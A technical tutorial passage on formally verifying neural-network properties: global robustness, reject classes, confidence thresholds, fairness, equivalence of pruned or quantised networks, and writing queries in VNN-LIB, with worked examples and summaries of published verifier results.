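Class 1 wins when x is negative, class 2 wins when x is greater than w, and both logits are zero in between. The strip of ties has width w. How wide it must be depends on which inputs have to agree:

- **Every pair within ε shares a top class.** A violation needs one input below 0 and another above w, which are more than w apart. No such pair lies within ε if w is at least ε.
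- **Every ball of radius ε has one top class shared by all its inputs.** A ball is an interval of length 2ε, so it can contain inputs on both sides of any strip narrower than 2ε. The width w must be at least 2ε.

For example, with ε = 0.1 and w = 0.15, every nearby pair shares a top class. But the ball around 0.075 runs from −0.025 to 0.175, so it contains some inputs where only class 1 wins and others where only class 2 wins. The ball version is the global form of Wurm's local property in which the shared class can be any class. A specification of just "global robustness with ties" doesn't determine which of the two widths is required.

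Either version is of little use if the deployed software breaks ties. If the software chooses the lowest-numbered class, the example network's output is class 1 up to x = w and class 2 immediately after. The strip protects a system only if a tie is treated as a refusal to answer.

### Four properties that a useful classifier can satisfy

Other repairs weaken the postcondition or exempt some pairs. In the table, x and x′ are any two inputs in the domain, and distances use the maximum norm. The last column gives values for which the small classifier satisfies each property on the whole plane.

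| Property | Requirement | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Global output-distance bound | If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ δ | δ = 4ε |
| Global Lipschitz condition | ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ | L = 4 |
| Reject class | If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then the network rejects x or x′, or gives both the same class | Reject if the top class leads by 1.5ε or less |
| Confidence threshold κ | If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then x and x′ have the same class | κ = 70%, ε = 0.28 |

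The global output-distance bound lets the class change wherever the margin is small. Unlike with a local bound, one proof covers every future input. Under a maximum-norm bound, any input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class throughout its ball, so a running system only has to compute the margin. In a box-shaped domain, the bound also limits how much the outputs of more distant inputs can differ. For example, ten steps of length ε connect two inputs that are 10ε apart, so their outputs are within 10δ of each other. However, someone must choose δ, and a large δ leaves few inputs with a sufficient margin.

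The global Lipschitz condition constrains every pair of inputs, however far apart, so the place where the network is steepest determines L for the whole domain. The network ReLU(40x − 2) − ReLU(40x − 2.04), which met the local condition around 0 with L = 1, needs L = 40 globally. If the steepest place lies among inputs that never occur, the global constant overstates how quickly the output can change elsewhere.

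### Rejecting inputs near a boundary

The reject class replaces the strip of ties with an explicit answer meaning "not robust here". Boetius and Leue, who take the definition from a 2021 paper by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, point out that it permits unstable behaviour on pure noise inputs as long as the network rejects them. Athavale and colleagues describe the network as rejecting an input when the top class's lead over the runner-up is below a limit derived from Lipschitz constants.

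For the small classifier, a perturbation of ε changes the gap between any two logits by at most 3ε. Suppose it rejects every input where the top class leads by 1.5ε or less. If it accepts two inputs with different top classes, the gap between those classes changes by more than 3ε from one input to the other, so the inputs are more than ε apart. This rule satisfies the property in the table, but it doesn't guarantee that the top class stays the same throughout the ball around an accepted input, because a nearby rejected input may have a different top class. Raising the limit to 3ε guarantees this too.

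The drawback is the number of rejected inputs. If inputs are spread evenly over the square with a and b between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1, the network rejects 14% of them with the lower limit and 28% with the higher limit. A network that rejects every input also satisfies the property, so a report should always give the rejection rate on realistic data.

### Requiring agreement only where the network is confident

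The confidence-based property of Athavale and colleagues amounts to class agreement around every input where the network's confidence exceeds κ. The network has to be confident at only one input of the pair. If it is 90% confident at x and 40% confident at a neighbour x′, the two must still have the same class. Its confidence therefore can't exceed κ within a distance ε of any class boundary, on either side.

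The small classifier satisfies this property for κ = 70% and ε = 0.28. The earlier upper bound on confidence implies that a confidence above 70% requires a lead above ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. A perturbation of 0.28 reduces any lead by at most 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, so the top class stays ahead. The property fails at ε = 0.283. At (100, 199.152), class 1 leads class 2 by 0.848 and has a confidence just over 70%. Subtracting 0.283 from a and adding it to b puts class 2 ahead.

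As in the local case, a specification can use the lead of 0.847 in place of the confidence threshold. This gives a somewhat stricter property that doesn't involve softmax.

As with relaxed robustness, a developer can make a network pass by shrinking its logits. Once no input in the domain has confidence above κ, no pair meets the precondition. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a calibration problem. But a specification can guard against it by also requiring that a stated share of correctly classified test inputs have confidence above κ.

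If a system can decline to answer, I think the reject class is better than a confidence threshold. Both properties exempt inputs near a decision boundary, but the rejection rate shows the extent of this drawback, while a confidence threshold can hide it.

### Turning a comparison into an ordinary query

Most verifiers accept one network, a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Boetius and Leue convert a property of several runs into this form by building a larger network that contains several copies of the original, a technique known as self-composition. Their paper writes δ for the input radius and ε for the output tolerance, the reverse of the convention here. For the global output-distance bound on the small classifier, the construction works like this:

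1. **Generate the pair.** A small auxiliary network takes four numbers, a, b, s and t, with s and t between −ε and ε. It outputs the inputs (a, b) and (a + s, b + t), and moves any coordinate that has left the domain back to the nearest limit.
2. **Run two copies.** Two copies of the classifier, with identical weights, process the two inputs.
3. **Check the outputs.** A second auxiliary network computes δ minus the largest difference between corresponding logits. The result is at least zero exactly when the pair complies.
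4. **Ask the verifier** to prove that this number is never negative for any a, b, s and t in the box.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the smallest possible result is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the property holds. With δ = 0.3, the values a = b = 1 and s = t = 0.1 give −0.1, so the verifier can return the pair (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) as a counterexample.

The auxiliary networks need no training and introduce no approximation. They use maxima, minima and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute exactly: max(u, v) equals ReLU(u − v) + v, and |u| equals max(u, −u). Step 1 takes the larger of each coordinate and its lower limit, then the smaller of the result and the upper limit. (The paper's text swaps the two operations, which would move every coordinate to one of its limits, whatever its original value.)

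The reject-class property combines conditions with "and" and "or". Each condition compares two scores and holds exactly when their difference is non-negative. The second auxiliary network takes the minimum of these differences for "and" and the maximum for "or". Boetius and Leue note that their formula for "same class" requires only a shared top class, so ties satisfy it. If the deployed system breaks ties, the specification should require the shared class to lead by a small positive margin.

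They prove that the larger network satisfies the ordinary property exactly when the original satisfies the global one, but report no experiments. Two copies contain twice as many ReLU units, so the number of linear cases can grow from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. A verifier that bounds each copy separately also does not use the fact that the two inputs are close. If a and b range from 0 to 1, the small classifier's first logit ranges from 0 to 4 in each copy, so separate bounds establish only that the two logits differ by at most 4. With ε = 0.1, they differ by at most 0.4.

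### What verifiers have proved

Athavale and colleagues tested the confidence-based property on fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons. The networks predict credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), bar exam success (Law School) and reoffending (COMPAS). For German Credit, the verifier Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved the property above 75%, even for large input distances. A search for the lowest provable threshold took 45 seconds and gave 75%. For the other three networks, Athavale and colleagues report proofs at thresholds above 50%, each in 50 seconds or less.

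The results near 50% are less impressive than they look, because the Adult and Law School networks have only two classes and their confidence therefore exceeds 50% except at ties. With a threshold of exactly 50%, the property is ordinary class agreement for all inputs except ties. By the collapse argument, if the numerical inputs are continuous and there is no strip of ties, a network that satisfies the property gives the same answer to all people with the same categorical attributes. Before counting such a proof as a success, one should check how often the network gives each answer.

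Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, studied networks whose units are logic gates with two yes-or-no inputs, such as NAND and XOR. Their networks have three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the class with the most active gates wins. They measure confidence as the winning class's share of all active output gates, not as a softmax probability, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable with those of Athavale and colleagues.

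The method divides each numerical attribute into at most 20 ranges, so these networks take whole numbers as inputs. The confidence threshold is still necessary to avoid the collapse, because moving one range at a time connects all values of an attribute. A solver for logical formulas searched for the lowest threshold at which the property holds. On Adult, no input reached the threshold it found for perturbations of four or five ranges, so those proofs cover no pairs. On a version of Adult with five income classes, some networks did have inputs that reached the threshold.

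Kresse and colleagues point out that Athavale and colleagues didn't check whether any input reached their lowest thresholds. Kresse and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the earlier running times, despite substantial correspondence. Some queries took minutes instead of less than 60 seconds, so the published times for the small conventional networks are uncertain.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verified a global output-distance bound on one chosen output. Their tool, SABRE, tracks the difference at every unit between the network's runs on the two inputs. If a unit's input is larger in the first run by some amount, its ReLU output is larger by between zero and that amount. When the resulting bound on the final difference is too loose, SABRE picks a unit and handles the case where its input is larger in the first run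 separately from the case where it is larger in the second, because knowing the sign of the difference allows a tighter bound in each case.

The table shows their results on 817 problems. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier tool that bounds the differences without splitting into cases, and continues only if RaVeN fails.

| Data | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
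|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 minutes | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 minutes | 9 | 33 | 36% |

SABRE averaged 86 seconds on the ACAS Xu problems it added and about 6.6 minutes on those for the convolutional MNIST network. Splitting on differences did worse overall on CIFAR-10, where SABRE added 23 problems and a variant that split on the state of a single unit in one run added 31. SABRE did worse than this variant at the smallest input distance, 1/256, but better at 3/256.

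These networks are much larger than those in the confidence experiments, but each image result covers only a small region of the input space. The domain for each problem is a box around one image in which no pixel changes by more than 12/256, and the pairs inside it differ by at most 3/256 per pixel. A proof therefore bounds how steeply the output changes near that image but doesn't cover the rest of the image space. For ACAS Xu, the domain comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark, so a proof is closer to a global guarantee. SABRE can also fail to decide a problem however long it runs, because knowing the sign of every difference doesn't determine its size.

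### Monotonicity as a property of two runs

Monotonicity takes the same form as global robustness, with a different relation between the two inputs. To require that score j never falls as input i rises, one writes:

for every x and x′ that agree on all inputs except i, if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then Nⱼ(x′) ≥ Nⱼ(x).

The condition that the other inputs agree is essential. Boetius and Leue omit it from their formula for a score that must not rise, so the other inputs can vary freely. Any two input vectors with the same value of input i then meet the precondition in both orders, so neither score may exceed the other. Score j can therefore depend only on input i. With the same omission, the small classifier's first logit, 3a + b, would violate the rising version because it falls from 6 at (1, 3) to 4.3 at (1.1, 1), although it rises with a whenever b stays fixed. To correct this, the first auxiliary network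 should generate x′ by copying x and changing only input i.

When the classifier's output is a decision, the postcondition should be stated in terms of the predicted class. For example, a lender might require that if applicant x gets a loan, then applicant x′, who has a higher income but is otherwise identical, also gets one.

### Fairness to similar individuals

Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. One version, dependency fairness, requires it to give the same class to any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. If the attribute has k possible values, Boetius and Leue run k copies of the network, one for each value, and require all the copies to share a top class.

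Requiring the same class for inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute doesn't force a single class on all inputs, because changing that attribute never leads from one income to another. If the other attributes may also differ by up to ε, the property does force a single class, because a chain of inputs can switch between two values of the sensitive attribute while moving the income by ε at each step. To avoid this, the specification must either keep the other attributes equal or add an exemption, such as a confidence threshold.

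When there are several sensitive attributes, the wording needs care. The formula of Athavale and colleagues covers only pairs that differ in all of them. If the list contains gender and ethnicity, a man and a woman of the same ethnicity are not compared. Requiring at least one sensitive attribute to differ closes this gap. Their experiments tested one attribute at a time:

| Network | Attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
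|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 50% | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 50% | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 50% | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 50% | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 99% | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 99.9% | Proved | 171 minutes |

The COMPAS network has three classes, so the softmax approximation can distort its confidence by up to 17 percentage points. Athavale and colleagues ran the network on a reported counterexample and found that its true confidence was 96.9%. They conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 96.9% and fair above 99.9%, and leave the range in between undecided. The guarantee above 99.9% is of little use unless the network often reaches that confidence.

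Kresse and colleagues compared pairs of inputs with equal non-sensitive attributes and searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which each logic-gate network is fair. Every search for gender and ethnicity finished within the eight-hour limit, except on German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, where almost all timed out. They confirmed that some input reaches each threshold found for these two attributes, so the proofs are not vacuous. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver far more than enlarging earlier layers, because more output gates allow more distinct confidence values.

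A proof of dependency fairness doesn't rule out discrimination. Boetius and Leue note that a developer can satisfy the property by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network. The network can still treat groups differently if another input, such as a postcode, carries much of the same information.

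## Requiring two networks to agree

Engineers often change a classifier after testing it, for example by pruning it (removing units), quantising it (storing its weights in fewer bits) or retraining it. If the new version is meant to behave like the old one, the old one can serve as the specification, so nobody has to define the right answer for each input. A counterexample is any input on which the two networks disagree.

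Comparing two networks' test accuracy doesn't show how often they agree. Two networks that are each 90% accurate disagree on 20% of the test inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones.

### Same class or similar scores

Let N be the old network and N′ the new one. Top-1 equivalence requires them to have the same top class at every covered input x. Equivalence within a tolerance δ requires

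‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ ≤ δ for every covered x.

Most papers call this ε-equivalence. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend it for networks that estimate quantities and top-1 equivalence for classifiers. A classifier also needs ε-equivalence if another component uses its scores. For example, dividing all the small classifier's weights by 100 gives a top-1 equivalent network, but its confidence at (1, 1) is 33.8% instead of 70.5%, so a system that acts only above 60% would no longer act there.

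Close outputs don't guarantee the same class either. Suppose compression changes the small classifier's logits from (3a + b, a + 2b, b) to (2.9a + b, 1.1a + 2b, b). For a between 0 and 1, no logit changes by more than 0.1. But at a = 1 and b = 1.9, the old logits are 4.9, 4.8 and 1.9, and the new ones are 4.8, 4.9 and 1.9, so the top class changes from 1 to 2.

As with perturbations, a maximum-norm tolerance of δ guarantees that both networks assign the same class wherever the old network's margin exceeds 2δ, which is 0.2 here. The margin at (1, 1.9) is 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover that point. The same condition works with the new network's margin, so a deployed system can check it without running the old network.

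### Why exact agreement rarely holds

Top-1 equivalence fails if a class boundary moves at all. The old boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the line b = 2a, and the new one is b = 1.8a. The networks disagree between these lines, which is 2.8% of the square with a and b from 0 to 1. A smaller change to the weights that still moved the boundary would narrow this strip but not eliminate it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore considers top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large regions after pruning.

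The formula in that paper requires only that every top class of the old network also be a top class of the new one. As with the non-strict form of class agreement, a new network that gives every class a score of zero therefore passes. A safer version requires that, wherever the old network has a single top class, the new network score that class strictly above the others.

### Agreement where the old network is confident

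The remedy in *Revisiting Differential Verification* is to exempt inputs on which the old network is unsure. For a threshold κ of at least 50%, the property requires that

for every covered x, if N's confidence in its top class is at least κ, then N′ has the same top class.

The paper writes δ for this threshold. In the example, when a is between 0 and 1, the old network is at most 53.5% confident wherever the two networks disagree. The property therefore holds on this range for κ = 55%, although top-1 equivalence fails.

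The condition requires agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least κ, so a developer can't satisfy it by shrinking the new network's logits. But where the old network's confidence is below κ, the new network may be 99% confident in a different class. If the system acts on confident answers, the specification should also include the same condition with the two networks swapped.

All three properties are hard to verify in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues proved that equivalence within a tolerance is coNP-complete, like the local robustness properties. Their proof turns a question about one network into a comparison of two. It builds a second network whose output differs enough from the first's to break equivalence only if the first can produce a forbidden output. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. It shows that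 the confidence version is coNP-hard, but the usual argument for membership in coNP, that counterexamples are quick to check, doesn't carry over to softmax.

### Tracking the difference between the networks

Bounding the outputs of the two networks separately overestimates how much they can differ, as it did for two copies of one network. For a and b between 0 and 1, separate bounds on the first logit allow a difference of 4, while the largest real difference is 0.1.

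Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, carries bounds on the difference itself through the layers:

1. **Start at zero.** Both networks receive the same input.
2. **Update the difference at each weighted sum.** If a value is u in the old network and u′ in the new one, with weights w and w′, then wu − w′u′ = w(u − u′) + (w − w′)u′. The term w(u − u′) carries the existing difference forward, and (w − w′)u′ adds the effect of the changed weight. For the first logit above, the total is 0.1a, which lies between 0 and 0.1.
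3. **Update it at each ReLU.** If both units are certainly active, the difference stays the same. If both are certainly inactive, it becomes zero. In cases where the states are uncertain, the verifier may have to use an approximate bound.
4. **Check the outputs.** If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, split the input region in half and repeat for each half.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses two identical networks to show the benefit of tracking the difference between networks directly. The tracked difference stays exactly zero, while separate bounds on each network accumulate errors and fail to prove that the outputs are equal.

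Tracking helps much less with top-1 equivalence. If class 1 leads class 2 by at least 0 in the old network and compression can reduce that lead by 0.2, the verifier can prove only that the new lead is at least −0.2. With κ = 60%, the earlier bound on confidence implies an old lead of at least 0.405. The new lead is then at least 0.205, so class 1 still leads class 2.

### What the verifiers proved

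VeryDiff, the tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification*, implements this method. The table shows how many cases were proved with and without tracking, and how many the general verifier αβ-CROWN proved where the paper reports a comparison. The time limit per case was two minutes, or ten minutes for the confidence property.

| Property | Networks | Cases | VeryDiff | Without tracking | αβ-CROWN |
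|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, δ = 0.05 | ACAS Xu, pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Tolerance, δ = 1 | MNIST, pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Tolerance, δ = 1 | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – |
| Top-1 | MNIST, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | – |
| Top-1 | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | – |
| Confidence | Particle jets, pruned and retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |
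| Confidence | Rice varieties, pruned | 640 | 236 | 200 | – |
| Confidence | Rice varieties, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 | – |

The top-1 equivalence cases cover small regions around test images, while the confidence cases cover boxes up to three standard deviations from the average input. The high counts for top-1 equivalence therefore don't mean it is the easiest property to satisfy.

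On cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speed-up over αβ-CROWN was 15.4 for ACAS Xu and 324.5 for particle jets, though the second figure is based on at most 18 cases. αβ-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples. For the pruned MNIST networks, it found 110 and VeryDiff found 62. VeryDiff's advantage from tracking shrinks as the two networks' weights differ more, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

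The particle-jet networks classify collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small networks are attractive because the hardware must filter data in real time. Of the 1,600 cases, 1,427 had real counterexamples. Pruning had reduced the accuracy of 17 of the 40 networks from about 75% to below 57%. Those 17 account for only 680 cases, so at least 747 of the counterexamples come from the other 23 networks, whose accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point, if at all.

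The threshold matters as much as the number of proofs. αβ-CROWN proved the confidence property for ten of the 40 networks, but for three of these, both it and VeryDiff needed a threshold of 99.99999%, so the proofs may cover very few inputs.

### A quantisation case

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) combines quantisation with an equivalence check. Its program looks for the smallest number of bits per layer that preserves the original network's classes on a set of known inputs. A verifier then searches regions around selected inputs for an input on which the two networks disagree. If it finds one, the program adds that input to the set and repeats the process.

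The table compares the result with GPFQ, a quantisation method that minimises each unit's error without checking equivalence. The Seeds dataset contains measurements of wheat grains, and the Iris dataset contains measurements of flowers.

| Network | Bits in each layer | Original accuracy | CEG4N | GPFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4, 3 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 23.3% |
| Seeds, 2 hidden units | 4, 3 | 88.1% | 85.7% | 64.3% |
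| Seeds, 15 hidden units | 4, 2 | 90.0% | 85.7% | 40.5% |
| MNIST, smaller | 4, 3 | 92.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, larger | 3, 3 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The program also quantised five ACAS Xu networks to between 5 and 14 bits per layer within minutes. It accepted the first candidate in every successful run, so the experiments never tested whether learning from counterexamples helps.

The proof for the Iris network covers only regions around three flowers, one per species, although Matos and colleagues write that the check guarantees an unchanged output. Answers could still change outside those regions, and the network lost ten percentage points of accuracy, so its answer changed on at least a tenth of the test flowers. For MNIST, the verifier succeeded when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary and timed out when all of them could.

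Their formula also differs from top-1 equivalence because it requires the quantised network to give one fixed class throughout each region and assumes that the original network does the same. If the original network changes class inside a region, a quantised network that matches it everywhere would fail.

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Later work has produced verifiers for quantised networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes one of them, QEBVerif, as able in principle to settle every case. VeryDiff's tests leave out quantised networks because, as of 2024, the available equivalence tools had no sound, general way to handle rounding errors. These errors matter especially here because quantisation changes how values are rounded.

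*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the property so that the two networks' outputs must stay within δ of each other for at least a stated share of the inputs in a region, measured by volume. The method handles both quantisation and pruning. It tracks the difference between the networks, replacing pruned units with zeros so that the layers still match, and uses the variance of that difference to bound how often it exceeds δ.

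They tested it on pruned CIFAR-10 networks with five layers of 2,048 units, far larger than any in *CEG4N*, but let only 30 pixels vary. With 5% pruning and δ = 0.075, the guarantee covered every input up to a radius of 0.310 and 99.99% of inputs up to 0.372. Across four levels of pruning, the 99.99% guarantee extended the radius by 9% to 20%. This gain is modest, given that the weaker property permits rare violations that an attacker could look for.

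Each proof applies to only one compressed network. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out that verifying one quantised version proves nothing general about versions produced with other settings, so an engineer who changes the number of bits has to verify the network again.

For large language models, the usual evidence is still a comparison of benchmark scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 17 published claims that compression had left a model practically unchanged. None could be checked against a standard that its author had set, such as a maximum acceptable difference in accuracy. The audit concludes that the reported evaluations are insufficient to support the claims, not that the claims are false. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) offers a formal method for large models, but it checks whether two implementations compute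 the same function, and compression usually changes the function. The method uses rules for replacing one group of operations with an equivalent one.

### Errors that the new network inherits

Equivalence can save work when a property of the old network has already been proved. If the old network never outputs a forbidden class in some region, a top-1 equivalent network never outputs it there either. An output-distance bound also carries over, but it becomes looser. If the old network's outputs move by at most d within a ball and the two networks stay within δ of each other, the new network's outputs move by at most d + 2δ, because the networks can differ by up to δ at both the reference input and the perturbed one.

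The new network inherits the old one's errors in the same way. Suppose the true class is 2 whenever b exceeds 1.5a, as in the earlier example. At (1, 1.7) the old and compressed versions of the small classifier both wrongly choose class 1. At (1, 1.9) compression happened to correct the old network's mistake, but the equivalence check reports the disagreement as a violation.

When engineers retrain a network to fix a known fault, the specification should state the correct behaviour for the inputs affected by the fault and require agreement with the old network on the others. Full equivalence is the wrong requirement because it would preserve the fault. For example, a top-1 equivalent replacement for the ACAS Xu networks that violated φ₈ would have kept the violation.

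## Writing the property for a verifier and checking it

A verifier needs one file for the network, usually in ONNX format, and another for the property. Many verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, the language used in the annual neural network verification competition. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property, and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description.

### Class agreement in VNN-LIB

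The small classifier has the logits (3a + b, a + 2b, b). In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, class agreement around (1, 1) at ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm looks like this, apart from an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.2))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.2))

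(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and three outputs. Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is a, X[1] is b and Y[0] is the score of class 1. The next four lines keep a and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The last line encodes the violation, in which class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. An input that satisfies this query is a counterexample, because it lies in the square and class 1 does not outscore both rivals there. If the query is unsatisfiable, class 1 outscores both rivals everywhere in the square, so the property holds.

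We can check the result by hand using the earlier formulas for class 1's lead. Its lead over class 2 is at least 1 − 3ε, or 0.4, and its lead over class 3 is at least 3 − 3ε, or 2.4, so the query is unsatisfiable. With bounds of 0.6 and 1.4, the query becomes satisfiable, for example at (0.6, 1.4), where the logits are 3.2, 3.4 and 1.4.

People often make mistakes when negating the postcondition. Class agreement requires class 1 to score higher than both class 2 and class 3, so the negation must use "or". If the last line used "and", a counterexample would need both other classes to match class 1 at the same input. Class 3 can do that only if a is zero or negative, so the mistaken query is unsatisfiable for every ε below 1, even though class agreement fails from ε = 1/3 onwards.

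### Why a verifier may not answer

Verifiers usually begin by computing bounds on the outputs. On the square above, the first logit lies between 3.2 and 4.8 and the second between 2.4 and 3.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that class 1 always has the larger logit, even though its lead never falls below 0.4. The ranges are too coarse to prove this because they don't account for both logits depending on the same a and b.

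*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes incomplete verifiers, which stop at this point and report "unknown", from complete ones. A complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each, until it has an answer or runs out of time. Splitting the square into quarters settles three of them. In the fourth, where a is at most 1 and b is at least 1, the first logit is at least 3.4 and the second at most 3.4, which still allows a tie. Splitting that quarter into four settles it.

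### What is awkward to write

**Nested conditions.** Some verifiers need a simple list of conditions. For these, a user can turn each alternative of an "or" into its own query, and the property holds if every query is unsatisfiable. In the tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, one MNIST image produces nine queries, the same as the number of rival digits. The number of queries can grow quickly. For example, a violation that joins ten two-way choices with "and" expands to 1,024 queries. The added layers that Afzal and colleagues use for confidence conditions avoid this growth.

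**Two runs.** Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies into a single network file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one in use, and that the verifier can't share what it learns about one copy with the other. Version 2.0 can declare both runs. The following query looks for two inputs within 0.1 of each other whose first logits differ by more than 0.5:

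```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [3]))

(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] V[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.5))
```

The "equal-to" keyword means that f and g are the same network file. The query is unsatisfiable for the small classifier because its first logit moves by at most 0.4. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

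**Non-linear distances.** A Euclidean ball around (1, 1) requires (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² ≤ ε². VNN-LIB can express this because it allows multiplication, but few verifiers accept such constraints. A linear region that contains the ball is a safe substitute, since a proof for the region also covers the ball. With a square of radius ε, class agreement can be proved only for ε below 0.333, while the true limit for the disc is 0.447. Cutting off the square's corners to make a regular octagon raises the provable limit to 0.414. The maximum-norm ball, which is the square in two dimensions, is a much worse substitute for images. With 784 pixels, its corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the edge of the Euclidean ball.

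The octagon also needs conditions that relate a to b. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, point out that many verifiers accept only fixed limits on each input separately.

A property may be stated in feet or degrees, while the network receives numbers that earlier software has rescaled or combined. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an example with two quantities, a₀ and a₁, where the network receives x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. VNN-LIB has variables only for the network's own values, so someone has to solve the equations and write "a₀ > 0" as "0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0".

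### VNN-LIB, Vehicle and CAISAR compared

Even without such complications, a ball around one MNIST image needs 1,568 input bounds, so a program has to write the query. Vehicle and CAISAR each provide a more readable language and translate it for the verifiers.

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested conditions | "And", "or" | "And", "or" | Also "not", "for all" and "there is" | Also "not", "if", "for all" and "there is" |
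| Several runs or networks | No, unless merged into one file | Yes | Yes, if the verifier supports it | Yes, by merging them automatically |
| Non-linear distances | Few verifiers accept them | Few verifiers accept them | Depends on the verifier | Depends on the verifier |
| Real-world units | The user converts them | The user converts them | The compiler converts them | The property can include calculations on the inputs |

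*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It is the first version with a formal grammar and an exact definition of what each query means. Because earlier versions lacked these, verifiers had adopted incompatible variants of the language. Verifiers don't have to support all of version 2.0, and they can report which parts they accept through a standard command. Roy and colleagues write that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to the new version.

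Vehicle's main advantage is that it converts units. A simple method of solving the conversion equations takes about n³ steps for n inputs, or 480 million for an MNIST image, but in tests by Daggitt and colleagues, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. The compiler must be able to invert the conversion. Vehicle also can't handle a property that nests "for all" and "there is", such as "every rejected input has an accepted input within ε", because a verifier only searches for a single satisfying assignment.

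CAISAR's main advantage is that it can send one property to nine verifiers. When a verifier can't handle part of a property, CAISAR turns that part into extra network operations. Alberti and colleagues give an example in which one network's output feeds a second, and another in which two networks' outputs must stay within 0.125 of each other. These examples contradict Daggitt and colleagues' statement that a CAISAR property can run only one network once. Alberti and colleagues' description of VNN-LIB as limited to a single network and to conditions joined by "and" doesn't fit version 2.0.

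### How hard the properties are to check

As mentioned earlier, Wurm proves that class agreement, the output-distance bound and the local Lipschitz condition are co-NP-complete. This claim has two parts.

First, a short description of a violation is quick to check. The violating input itself might need very long numbers, so Wurm's description instead lists which ReLU units are active and which output condition fails. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is linear, and efficient algorithms can check whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution. A network without ReLU units, like the small classifier, has only one linear case, so checking it is always fast.

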